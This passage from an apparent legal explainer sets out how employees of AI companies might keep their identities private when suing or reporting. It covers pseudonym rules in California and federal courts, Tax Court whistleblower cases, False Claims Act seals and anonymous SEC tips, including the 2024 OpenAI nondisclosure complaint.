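6. There must be no less restrictive way to protect her, such as blacking out her address or ordering the parties to keep certain documents confidential.

If the judge refuses to let her use a pseudonym, she has to amend the complaint to include her name. If she doesn't ask for permission, the judge may throw out the complaint without letting her correct it, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, which cites a 2025 case brought by the Santa Ana police officers' association.

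The judge must make express findings of fact, which is difficult if the plaintiff has filed arguments but no evidence. *Roe v. Smith* allows for rare cases in which the danger is obvious without further evidence, but a retaliation suit is unlikely to be one. Judges may consider the federal factors, including those from the garment workers' case, when deciding whether an interest is strong enough. But the plaintiff must still satisfy every condition on California's list, whereas a federal judge weighs the factors against one another.

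A few statutes allow pseudonyms outright, for example in suits over sexually explicit images distributed without consent or over interference with access to health care. None of the statutes the Court of Appeal listed in the Cisco case covers whistleblowers.

### Why the company's consent is not enough

An AI company might agree to let a former employee sue as Jane Doe, perhaps to keep settlement talks friendly, but its consent would not be enough. The Court of Appeal described the public as a "third stakeholder" whenever someone wants to close part of a court record, and held that judges must protect the public's right of access even when the parties agree. Volokh's nine-page guide, *The Law of Pseudonymous Litigation in California* (2026), which Reason excerpted in December, opens its section on procedure with this rule.

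Outsiders can enforce the rule: a newspaper or an advocacy group can oppose the pseudonym, as the Coalition did, and appeal at once if the judge allows it. California's appeals courts, unlike the federal ones, decide for themselves how the law applies to undisputed facts, so an employee who wins permission to use a pseudonym on thin evidence could lose it on an appeal by an organization she never sued. By Volokh's count in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Takeaways for California Lawyers from the Second District's New Pseudonymity Case* (2025), *Roe v. Smith* is only the third binding California decision to deal expressly with pseudonyms, so it is still uncertain how the courts will treat a whistleblower.

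### The Cisco engineer and his family in India

The Cisco case is the closest California has to a precedent for an employee of a technology company. A state agency, then called the Department of Fair Employment and Housing, sued Cisco on behalf of an engineer. It alleged that two supervisors had treated him unfavorably because he is Dalit, the lowest group in India's traditional caste system. The engineer asked the agency to keep his name out of the case. The agency gave the trial judge evidence that people in India regularly attack those they consider lower caste, that he had relatives there who could be in danger if their caste became known, and that the disclosure could hurt his chances of finding another job.

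The trial judge refused to allow the pseudonym. He found the fears about future employment speculative. He declined to consider the relatives because he knew of no case in which a court had taken conditions in another country into account.

In *Department of Fair Employment and Housing v. Superior Court* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had erred. A risk of physical retaliation against family members can justify a pseudonym wherever they live, since a person may fear for relatives more than for herself. But the person asking must prove the risk with evidence about the particular relatives, showing how likely they are to be harmed and how severe the harm would be. The court did not grant the pseudonym itself but told the trial judge to reconsider. It did not criticize his finding that the career fears were speculative.

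This ruling could help some AI employees, such as an engineer who reports that a foreign government is stealing her company's model weights and whose parents live in that country. She would need evidence that the government punishes the relatives of people who expose it, and that it could do the same to her parents. A general account of the country's human rights record would probably be too vague.

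Cisco knew who the engineer was throughout the case, and the court noted that hiding his name from the company would have raised serious constitutional concerns. The two supervisors had no pseudonyms. In 2023 the agency dropped its claims against them but continued to sue Cisco (Fortune, 2023). By then, the public record had linked the supervisors' names to the accusation for years.

### Death threats in a dispute over AI vocals

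On November 18, 2026, Los Angeles judge Kristin Escalante found enough danger to let a music producer use a pseudonym in his lawsuit against Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West. The producer had sued over unpaid work that included hundreds of AI-generated vocal recordings. MyNewsLA's *Judge Grants Man Limited Bid to Remain Anonymous in Suit vs. Ye* (2026) reports that he wants at least $220,000, while TMZ's *Kanye West Lawsuit* (2026) puts the figure at $110,000 plus further damages.

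The producer asked to use a pseudonym mainly because of threats from Ye's fans. He said that they had repeatedly threatened to kill him, and that some had called for people to track him down and kill him on a specific date. He also said that the fans had threatened his family and that a representative of Ye's company, Yeezy, had encouraged them. Escalante reviewed his evidence under seal and found that he had an overriding interest in being free from threats of harm and harassment.

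He also asked to withhold only his legal name, his address and information identifying his family, leaving every allegation and ruling open to the public. The protection he got is limited to public court papers before trial and doesn't cover the trial itself. Ye's lawyers can use his real name when they investigate and interview witnesses, so quite a few people may learn it. The lawyers or an outsider can also ask the judge to reconsider.

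The ruling does not bind other judges, but it is a useful model for an AI employee. The producer feared Ye's fans, so a pseudonym could help him even though Ye's side knew his name. The couple in *Roe v. Smith* could not explain how a pseudonym would protect them from the people they had sued, who already knew who they were.

### The evidence a lab employee would need

If Dana sued in San Francisco Superior Court, she would need to describe specific threats under oath and attach the messages. It would help to show that the senders did not yet know her name or where to find her. If nobody had threatened her yet, she could point to attacks on the company's other critics, as the plaintiffs in the xAI case did, and show that her case was likely to attract the same attackers. Press attention might also help. *Roe v. Smith* notes that some courts count a lack of media coverage against a pseudonym,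 because a plaintiff is more likely to be harmed when the public is watching her case.

She would also have to explain why smaller measures would not work. If she feared only that strangers would come to her house, the judge could hide her address and leave her name in the record.

Fear of losing a career would probably not justify a pseudonym on its own, even if the fear were reasonable. The trial judge in *Roe v. Smith* found the couple's worry about employers well founded, and the Court of Appeal still held that such a fear could not outweigh public access. Dana could try to distinguish her case with hard evidence, such as an email in which her former manager asks other labs not to hire her, because the court stressed that the couple's fears were "wholly conclusory". But the court compared those fears with violence and deportation, and even a well-documented blacklist is much less serious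 than either, so the email would help her retaliation claim more than her request for a pseudonym.

Dana can also argue that the public will never hear about the safety failure if she drops the case. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument about discouraging other plaintiffs, but only because it would have applied to every defamation suit. It is still an open question whether the argument carries more weight when the plaintiff is reporting a danger to the public.

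### Privacy through arbitration

Some employees will never file in open court because they have agreed to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who replaces the judge and jury. People who apply for a job at OpenAI accept its *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting the application. The agreement covers claims about whistleblowing, retaliation and the end of their employment.

Arbitration can suit an employee who wants to avoid publicity. She sends her demand to the company instead of filing a public complaint, so a future employer who searches court records will not find it, and she does not have to prove an overriding interest. OpenAI also pays most of the costs. But OpenAI will still know who she is, and the privacy may not last. If either side later asks a court to enforce the arbitrator's decision, the usual rules on public access apply to what they file.

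In return, she gives up a jury, and each side may question only three fact witnesses under oath before the hearing unless the arbitrator allows more. If nine people knew about the monitoring outage, Dana would have to choose among them. She also cannot combine her case with those of colleagues, although the garment workers' safety depended partly on their numbers. If she proves that OpenAI punished her for a safety report, the finding does not bind the company in other employees' cases, so a colleague dismissed for the same reason would have to prove everything again.

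When a case goes to arbitration, the public loses access to the complaint, the evidence and the judge's reasons, which might have shown journalists and other employees that a safety system failed. The public may still learn part of the story, because OpenAI's agreement leaves employees free to report to government agencies and to talk about their retaliation claims. The agreement also exempts claims that federal law bars from forced arbitration, including whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create a similar ban for AI whistleblowers' claims.

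An employee's arbitration agreement also does not bind a government agency that sues over the employee's treatment. The Cisco engineer had signed one covering discrimination and retaliation, and Cisco tried to use it to force the state's lawsuit into arbitration. The California Court of Appeal refused in *Department of Fair Employment and Housing v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2022) because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. The case stayed in open court, so the engineer needed a pseudonym to keep his name private.

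## Suits over whistleblower rewards: the Tax Court, the Panama Papers source and the False Claims Act

Under some American laws, the government pays people who report wrongdoing a share of the money it recovers. To collect it, an insider may have to go to court, either because an agency has refused to pay her or because the law requires her to start the lawsuit herself. The case can expose her as the source because, unlike in an ordinary pay dispute, she has to explain what she reported and about whom. An agency may have kept that information confidential for years.

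### The Tax Court's privacy rule

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, pays awards to people whose information helps it collect unpaid tax. Someone who thinks the IRS wrongly refused her an award can ask the US Tax Court to review the decision. Tax Court cases, like those in other courts, are normally public.

Since 2012 the U.S. Tax Court has had a procedure for whistleblowers who want to stay anonymous. Under *Rule 345*, the whistleblower files a motion with her petition, setting out "a sufficient, fact-specific basis for anonymity". The petition and everything else in the case stay under seal until the judge rules on the motion, so asking for anonymity does not itself reveal who she is.

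The judge weighs the harm a whistleblower would suffer from being named against the public's interest in knowing who she is. This test comes from an earlier Tax Court case, *Whistleblower 14106-10W v. Commissioner of the IRS* (2011), in which a whistleblower feared retaliation and professional ostracism. The court used the Second Circuit's ten factors to decide whether the whistleblower could remain anonymous. Its published opinion also leaves out the name of the whistleblower's lawyer to help protect the client's identity.

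The first rulings under Rule 345 favored anonymity. In 2014 Judge Diane Kroupa let three whistleblowers hide their names for reasons ranging from death threats to fear of ostracism, according to The Employment Law Group's *Rule 345 Provides a New Shield for IRS Whistleblowers*. The government did not oppose any of the requests. In one case, *Whistleblower 13412-12W*, the whistleblower argued among other things that employers would not want to hire a known tax whistleblower. Other federal courts usually reject that kind of fear as grounds for anonymity. Anonymity is probably easier to get in these cases because the opponent is the IRS, which already knows the whistleblower's name and is not defending itself against an accusation of fraud.

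### The accountant with eleven cases

A retired accountant's case tested the limits of this generosity. He had been a partner in an accounting firm for two decades and now helped his wife run a financial advisory business. In 2010 he told the IRS that he had concluded from a listed company's public filings that it had underpaid its tax. The IRS looked into some of his allegations, collected nothing as a result, and refused him an award in 2016.

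He asked the Tax Court to review the refusal and to keep his name out of the case. He said that clients routinely blacklist known whistleblowers and that exposure would strain his marriage. He also feared retribution from state officials, because another of his reports concerned a business linked to the governor's family. By then he had brought 11 Tax Court cases involving more than two dozen taxpayers, none of which had employed him, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court Requires Specific Factual Showing of Harm for Whistleblower Anonymity* (2017).

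Judge Halpern denied the accountant's request for anonymity in 2017. He noted that five earlier whistleblowers who won anonymity had each identified a taxpayer who could hurt them and would probably want to. The accountant had not, and Halpern called his fears speculative. Halpern added that he might still have given the accountant the benefit of the doubt, at least for a time, if the man had not been a "serial filer". He thought the public could not judge how much work serial filers make for the court without knowing who they are.

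The accountant appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Ginsburg (2019), in *In re Sealed Case*, adopted the same kind of balancing test as other federal courts. He recommended five factors as a starting point, taken from a 1993 decision of the Fourth Circuit:

- whether the person is only trying to escape the annoyance and criticism that come with any lawsuit, or wants to keep something sensitive and highly personal private
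- whether naming her could lead to physical or mental harm in retaliation, either to her or, more seriously, to innocent people outside the case
- how old the people are whose privacy is at stake
- whether she is suing a government or a private party
- whether her anonymity would be unfair to the other side

Judges need not address all five factors and may consider others. None of the five refers to the loss of a career. The accountant had argued that Halpern gave too little weight to economic and professional harm, but Ginsburg did not decide this because he found a simpler error.

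The error was in the reasoning about serial filers. The public can learn that a person files many claims without learning his name. The Tax Court can describe his history in its opinion, as Halpern had done, or give him the same pseudonym in every case. Ginsburg suggested that the pseudonym could include a running count, as in "John Doe (51)".

The IRS had also argued that someone who works from public documents does not face the same risk of retaliation as an insider. Ginsburg agreed, but he said this affected only how much the accountant needed anonymity and did not increase the public's interest in knowing his name. An AI company employee who reports what she saw at work would have a stronger argument than the accountant that she needs anonymity.

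The appeals court sent the case back for a fresh decision, and the accountant lost again. At a hearing in February 2020, Halpern asked the accountant whether he feared physical harm. He mentioned a man who was in federal prison over matters the accountant had reported in a different case. The man had never threatened him and might not have known of his role. The accountant put the chance that the man would link him to the report at "between 2 and 20 percent". He had also conceded in writing that it would be unreasonable for clients to fear being associated with a whistleblower.

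In *Whistleblower 14377-16W v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2021), Halpern no longer held the accountant's serial filing against him but still found no sufficient, fact-specific reason for anonymity. He also ruled that a whistleblower's past secrecy does not count in favor of anonymity, although earlier exposure counts against it. The Third Circuit does count past secrecy in the whistleblower's favor. In the same opinion, Halpern upheld the denial of the award, more than eleven years after the accountant reported to the IRS.

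The D.C. Circuit has since put more emphasis on the plaintiff's burden. In a refinery's case against the federal environmental agency, the D.C. Circuit (2020) wrote that speculative claims of harm are not enough. It also held that the fairness factor does not count when the opponent already knows the plaintiff's identity. In June the D.C. Circuit (2026) again told judges to begin with the five factors, but under a "strong presumption against pseudonymous litigation".

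### The alleged source of the Panama Papers

In 2023 a person who claimed to have leaked the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents about the secret offshore holdings of politicians, celebrities and criminals, sued Germany in federal court in Washington. According to *Plaintiff seeks to anonymously sue Germany for alleged breach of contract*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the plaintiff said Germany's federal police had agreed to pay 5 million euros for the files, plus 10% of any money the government recovered above 50 million euros. He got the first payment. The police later told him they had recovered only 13.5 million euros. That same month ICIJ, which had coordinated the original reporting on the papers, reported that Germany had recovered $195.7 million. He wanted at least $14.5 million more.

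He could not claim the money without saying he was the source. His first request to use a pseudonym was two pages long and did not apply the legal test, so Chief Judge James Boasberg denied it but let him try again. Tax Notes' *Alleged Panama Papers Source Can Proceed Under Pseudonym* (2023) contains the full text of Boasberg's ruling on the second request.

The deciding factor was the danger of violence. The plaintiff pointed to the murders of two journalists, in Malta and Slovakia, whose investigations had drawn on the Panama Papers. He also cited a drama on Russian state television that showed violence against the leaker, and said he faced similar threats from China, Saudi Arabia and drug traffickers. Nobody had threatened him directly. Boasberg acknowledged that the only evidence was the complaint and a declaration signed with a pseudonym, and that it might not hold up later. But he found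 the fear specific enough because of the public record of retaliation against people who had worked on the same leak. The plaintiffs in the xAI case later relied on the same kind of evidence.

This also settled the first factor in the plaintiff's favor. His name would not normally count as intimate information, but Boasberg treated it as sensitive because of what could happen to him if it came out. The plaintiff had said he cared more about his safety than his reputation or career. On fairness, he said Germany already knew who he was, so a pseudonym would not hamper its defense. Boasberg considered the other two factors neutral because the plaintiff was an adult and a contract claim for his own benefit gave the public no special need to know his name, even though the defendant was a government.

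The plaintiff also asked to hide his name from the court itself, because hackers had breached the federal courts' computers. He offered an email address and a secret passphrase instead. Boasberg refused and gave him 21 days to file his name, address and telephone number under seal. The judge noted that a family hiding from the Taliban had been required to file theirs.

The plaintiff abandoned the case and filed a nearly identical one in New York. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alleged Panama Papers Leaker Still May Not Sue in Federal Court* excerpts the ruling of Magistrate Judge Gary Stein, who made the same demand. The plaintiff distrusted the judge's staff and feared that a future president might force the court to reveal his name. Stein offered to accept the information on paper, outside the electronic filing system, but said he would recommend dismissing the case if the plaintiff did not agree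 by February 8, 2024. A person can send a tip anonymously but must be willing to give the judge her name if she wants to sue.

### How a False Claims Act suit begins in secret

The False Claims Act is more likely than tax law to cover a safety failure. Under the Act, companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money, or make false statements that matter to such claims, owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. The law lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what the case brings in. In the 2025 fiscal year, relators filed a record 1,297 suits and received about $330 million, according to Phelps Dunbar's *The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals Rebuffs the Challenge* (2026).

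Unlike the Tax Court's whistleblowers, a relator doesn't have to ask for secrecy at the start, because the statute requires it. Judge Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, sets out most of the procedure:

1. **Filing.** The relator files her complaint under seal and gives a copy only to the government. Only the government and the court know her name, and the company does not even know that there is a case, as the law firm MoloLamken explains in *Can whistleblowers remain anonymous under the False Claims Act?*.
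2. **Investigation.** The seal lasts at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. The department can ask the judge for more time if it has good cause, and it often does so repeatedly, so a case can stay sealed for years.
3. **The government's decision.** The department can join the case and take over the main responsibility for it. If it declines, the relator can continue on her own.
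4. **Unsealing.** The judge opens the complaint and the relator has it delivered to the company, which must then respond. Unless the judge has agreed to hide her name, anyone can now read it.

The seal gives the government time to investigate before the company knows about the suit. It also protects the relator, but only while it lasts, and she does not control when it ends. She must also keep the complaint secret, so she cannot warn the public by publishing it.

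### Staying unnamed after the seal lifts

The Federal Bar Association (2016) points out that the Act gives relators no explicit way to stay anonymous after the case is unsealed. They have to ask the court for a pseudonym like any other plaintiff, and courts refuse most of these requests. In *Doe v. Boston Scientific* (2012), the federal trial court in Washington treated a relator's request to hide his name as a request to extend part of the seal, so he had to overcome a strong presumption in favor of public access.

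The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *How Courts Evaluate Whether to Allow Anonymous Whistleblower Proceedings* collects rulings from around the country. In 2017 a New York judge refused anonymity to a relator who had sued the drug company UCB. He no longer worked there, and nobody else had a reason to retaliate against him. A Pennsylvania judge rejected a relator's general fears of retaliation and stigma in a 2019 suit against Gilead, another drug company. In a Mississippi case against Lincare in 2017, the government argued against keeping the relator's name secret.

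A relator who still works for the defendant has more to fear, but some judges tell her to rely on the Act's ban on retaliation. Farrell Fritz's *Medicaid Fraud Whistleblower Loses Bid To Keep His Name Out* describes a case in which the judge called the fear of reprisals at work speculative and said the ban would protect the relator. Relators in California can cite the garment workers' case, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected similar reasoning.

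The clearest success in the coalition's list is a 2022 Texas case against Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. The relator had exposed practices at its clinics and faced specific threats of violence, so the danger was physical, as it was for the Panama Papers plaintiff. The judge refused Planned Parenthood's request to reveal the relator's identity.

A relator who loses her request for a pseudonym may not be able to protect her identity by dropping the case before anyone reads it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey has written that parties should expect to be identified even after a case is over. Anyone who wants the file to stay closed must show that opening it would cause a clearly defined and serious injury. The court cited a 2013 Tennessee ruling against a relator who had withdrawn his suit and feared for his career. In another case, the drug company Janssen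 asked to unseal a complaint that its relators had already withdrawn, and the Third Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the company had an improper motive. *Can I Just Be John Doe?* takes this to mean that only such a motive could have kept the complaint sealed.

Some relators set up a company and sue in its name, so the public sees the company's name instead of theirs when the case becomes public. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Protecting Your Identity in Whistleblower Lawsuits* lists this as one of the two most common methods, along with pseudonyms, but warns that neither guarantees permanent anonymity. The defendant can ask in discovery whose knowledge the complaint rests on.

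The arrangement can also fail on a technicality. Volkhoff, LLC sued Janssen in 2016, and an amended complaint later replaced the company with a Jane Doe. After the trial judge dismissed the case, the notice of appeal named Volkhoff, which was no longer a party, so the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal.

### An AI company that skips its safety tests

Suppose Dana's company supplies a model that summarizes patients' records for a federal health agency, which pays $2 million a month. The contract requires the company to test every update for dangerous errors before releasing it, and to certify with each invoice that it has done so. To meet a deadline, the company stops testing but keeps sending the certificates. Dana works on the testing team and has an email from a vice president approving this. After five months the agency has paid $10 million.

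The Act was written for cases like this. Each invoice is a claim for government money, its attached certificate is false, and the email shows that a senior manager knew this. The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay, and the contract makes testing a condition of every payment. If the court treated the whole $10 million as the government's loss, the company would owe $30 million plus penalties, and Dana could receive up to $9 million. The company would argue that the loss was much smaller because the summaries were mostly accurate.

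Small changes to the facts would defeat Dana's case. If the company had promised to test its updates only in a blog post, and had no federal customers, there would be no claim for government money. If the agency's staff knew about the missing tests and kept paying, the company could argue that the tests did not matter to the agency. And if the company had misled its investors instead of the government, Dana would have to go to the securities regulator, which runs a separate reward program. The Act would therefore not cover many serious safety failures, including those where a company releases a dangerous model to the public but has made no false statement to a federal customer.

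The seal would give Dana some time to look for another job while the Justice Department investigated. But once investigators asked for the test logs, managers would start to wonder which member of the testing team had talked. When the seal lifted, she would need evidence of something like the threats in the Planned Parenthood case to keep her name off the complaint.

She could also lose her anonymity and her case through a government decision. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a contractor that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government declined to join while the case was sealed. It later stepped in to have the suit dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate. On November 13, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. United States*, Judge Willett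 (2026) upheld the dismissal of both the suit and her retaliation claim against Ventavia.

Jackson's case resembles Dana's because both concern test results for a product the government was buying. Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, judges must grant the government's request to dismiss a relator's suit in all but the most exceptional cases. An administration that depends on a company's model, or wants to promote it, might make such a request. It can do so long after the relator's name has become public.

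### The constitutional challenge to relators

Relators' suits may not survive in their present form. Some defendants argue that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, Congress cannot let private people enforce federal law on the government's behalf. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they used false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance program. In 2024 a Florida judge dismissed the case, ruling that relators are federal officers, whom the president or another authorized official must appoint.

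On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed that ruling. Branch wrote that a relator is not an officer because she does not hold a continuing position: her role ends with her case, she gets a single payment if she wins, and nobody can replace her if she drops out. Four other appeals courts had already reached the same result. The Eleventh Circuit left two further objections for the trial judge to decide: that the president has too little control over relators, and that only the president may exercise the power to bring such suits.

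The Third Circuit heard another challenge in March 2026 and then sent the case to mediation, and a further challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Third Circuit case concerns an award of $1.64 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question.

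For now, Dana could sue in San Francisco, because the Ninth Circuit upheld relators' suits in 1993. But these cases take years. Zafirov's is back before the trial judge seven years after she filed it. If the Supreme Court ruled against relators while Dana's case was pending, she could lose her claim to a reward after the trial court had made her name public.

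## Anonymous tips to the US securities regulator: the 2024 OpenAI complaint

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, also pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers. Unlike a relator under the False Claims Act, an SEC whistleblower does not have to sue, because the SEC brings the case itself. She can send her information through a lawyer and withhold her name from the agency, at least at first. In 2024, people from OpenAI used this program to complain about the company's contracts.

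### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

The whistleblowers filed their complaint in June 2024, soon after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements. On July 1 they sent a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The public therefore does not know how many there were.

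Kohn's firm set out four alleged violations in a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The ban on disparaging OpenAI made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
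- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained securities violations.
- Employees gave up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement would have made anonymous reporting impossible for anyone who obeyed it, since employees identify themselves when they ask their employer for permission to report. Kohn also said the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law. He wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell current and former staff that they could report to the SEC anonymously.

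The letter became public within two weeks, when Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the press. The office said it had received the letter from legally protected whistleblowers. The SEC must protect a whistleblower's identity, but its rules do not bind a senator's staff. The whistleblowers' names still did not come out, although one of them spoke to a Washington Post reporter for *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The subject of the complaint probably helped to protect them, because anyone who had signed OpenAI's standard agreements could have written it. Far fewer people could have written a complaint about a failed safety test that only a few knew about.

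OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. This addressed the first allegation but did not directly address the consent requirement or the awards.

Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On August 1 Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company had changed its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. It remains unclear whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The agency normally keeps its investigations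 confidential, so the public might not have learned of one that ended without charges.

### Filing through a lawyer

Suppose Dana, the invented AI engineer, wants to report her company to the SEC without giving her name and still be able to claim an award. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) sets out what she and her lawyer have to do:

1. Dana completes the SEC's tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
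2. The lawyer verifies her identity, reviews the form, and certifies that it is complete and, as far as the lawyer knows, true.
3. The lawyer submits the information online, by mail or by fax, with the lawyer's contact details instead of Dana's. Investigators can then send their questions to the lawyer.
4. If the SEC brings a case and wins more than $1 million in penalties and other payments, it posts a notice on its website. Dana then has 90 days to claim an award, and she must put her name on the claim form.
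5. The SEC verifies her identity before it pays her.

Her tip is anonymous when she makes it and becomes confidential if she claims the money. She has to give her name when she applies, which may be years after the tip, and before she knows whether she will get anything. If the SEC never brings a large enough case, or if she decides the money is not worth the risk, the agency may never learn who she is.

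The SEC can ask for Dana's name sooner, and it needs only "concerns" that she deliberately lied to do so. An honest mistake is not supposed to trigger a request. Before filing, Dana must give her lawyer irrevocable permission to hand over the signed form if the SEC makes such a request. The lawyer then has seven days to comply.

According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections* (2017), an anonymous tipster must have a lawyer to be eligible for an award. Someone who does not want an award can leave out their name and contact details and file without a lawyer. The online form asks whether the tip is being filed under the whistleblower program. People who give their names must answer yes to get the program's additional confidentiality protections, even if they do not want an award.

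If the SEC pays Dana, its public announcement will not identify her. The National Law Review notes that the agency gives no information about the whistleblower when it announces an award. Bloomberg's *SEC Awards Whistleblower $37 Million For Aiding Investigation* reports that the tipster met SEC staff and pointed them to witnesses and documents, but it does not name the case. Leaving out the case matters nearly as much as leaving out the name, because the case would identify the company, and Dana's former colleagues could then work out who the tipster was.

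If the SEC denies her an award, she can appeal to a federal appeals court within 30 days. She might have to argue for her anonymity again there, as the accountant with eleven tax cases did.

### When the SEC can reveal a whistleblower's identity

The SEC may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal who a whistleblower is, but the rule has exceptions. FindLaw reproduces the main ones:

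- The SEC can give the information to a defendant when the law requires this in a case that the SEC has filed, or in a public case filed by another authority with which it shared the tip.
- It can share the information with the Justice Department, other regulators, state attorneys general conducting criminal investigations, and foreign authorities, if it decides that this is necessary to protect investors and enforce the law.
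- It can make disclosures that the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on the government's records about individuals, permits.

The first exception is the most dangerous for Dana, because the defendant may well be her employer. It is most likely to matter if the company fights the case and the SEC needs her as a witness. Even if the SEC does not have her name, it may have to give the company documents that point to her. The American authorities in the second group must keep her identity confidential, as the SEC must, but that law does not bind foreign ones. The SEC decides what assurances to ask of them.

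The SEC's rules, collected in Cooley's *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*, also allow it to tell another government award program the identity of a whistleblower who has claimed an award, so that the two programs don't both pay her for the same case.

### How many tips lead to awards

Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC made 65 individual awards, worth more than $158 million in total, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The previous year, it awarded $60 million to 48 people. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still sees little sign that the program will return to the very large awards it once made.

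The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, leaving about 15,000 from everybody else. The SEC did not publish what share of the tips was anonymous. About 11% concerned corporate disclosures and financial reports, the most likely category for an AI safety complaint.

An insider therefore can't rely on receiving an award. In the same year, the SEC refused awards to 275 people, and it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. Waiting to report until after finding another job may be safer, but it may also reduce the award.

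### Contracts that keep employees away from the SEC

The complaint against OpenAI relied heavily on Rule 21F-17. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, with an exception for certain information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality.

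The rule applies to any "person", not only to companies with publicly traded shares, which matters for AI because many labs have been privately owned. Kohn's firm read the SEC's rules the same way, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). Requiring employees to get their employer's consent before talking to the SEC conflicts with the rule fairly directly. Making them give up awards is a less obvious violation, since they remain free to talk, but it removes a strong reason to do so.

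The SEC has enforced the rule against other companies. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert QA SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies* counts five that settled in 2023 over employment agreements or practices. Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* reports seven later settlements. The question of authority is serious because Congress wrote the statute that pays and protects whistleblowers, but the SEC itself wrote the ban on impeding them. Companies that settle don't ask a judge to decide whether the agency had the power to do that.

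Even if the rule is valid, it protects only conversations with the SEC about securities law. A contract does not violate the rule by barring an employee from describing a dangerous model to a newspaper.

### Digital Realty and the order of events

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the award program, also lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate against them. Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty, sued under it after he lost his job. He had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

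The decision gave employees a reason to contact the government early. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the decision contributed to that year's record number of tips.

The SEC later rewrote its rules to match. According to Cooley's copy of the rules, an employee must now give the SEC her information in writing before the retaliation happens, and she must reasonably believe that it relates to a possible securities violation. An employee who is dismissed on Tuesday for complaining to her manager on Monday does not meet the timing requirement by filing with the SEC on Wednesday.

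The company must also have punished Dana for something the statute protects. Giving information to the SEC qualifies, but if she did that anonymously, she may struggle to prove that the company knew. Her complaint to her manager is easier to prove, but an internal complaint generally counts only if another law, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects it. At a privately owned company, often no such law does.

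An anonymous filing through a lawyer leaves useful evidence. Dana's lawyer has a signed form and a record of when the filing went to the SEC. Someone who sent an unsigned tip without a lawyer might struggle to prove that she sent it.

The protected act must also concern the same subject as the report to the SEC. An OpenAI employee could have become an SEC whistleblower by reporting an illegal nondisclosure clause, even without evidence of securities fraud. But that report would not have protected her from retaliation for separately warning that a model was unsafe.

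### Is a dangerous model a securities violation?

A tip to the SEC has to be about a possible violation of federal securities laws. These laws forbid fraud in share sales by both private and public companies, so they apply to an AI lab that raises money from a few large investors, but they do not require its models to be safe.

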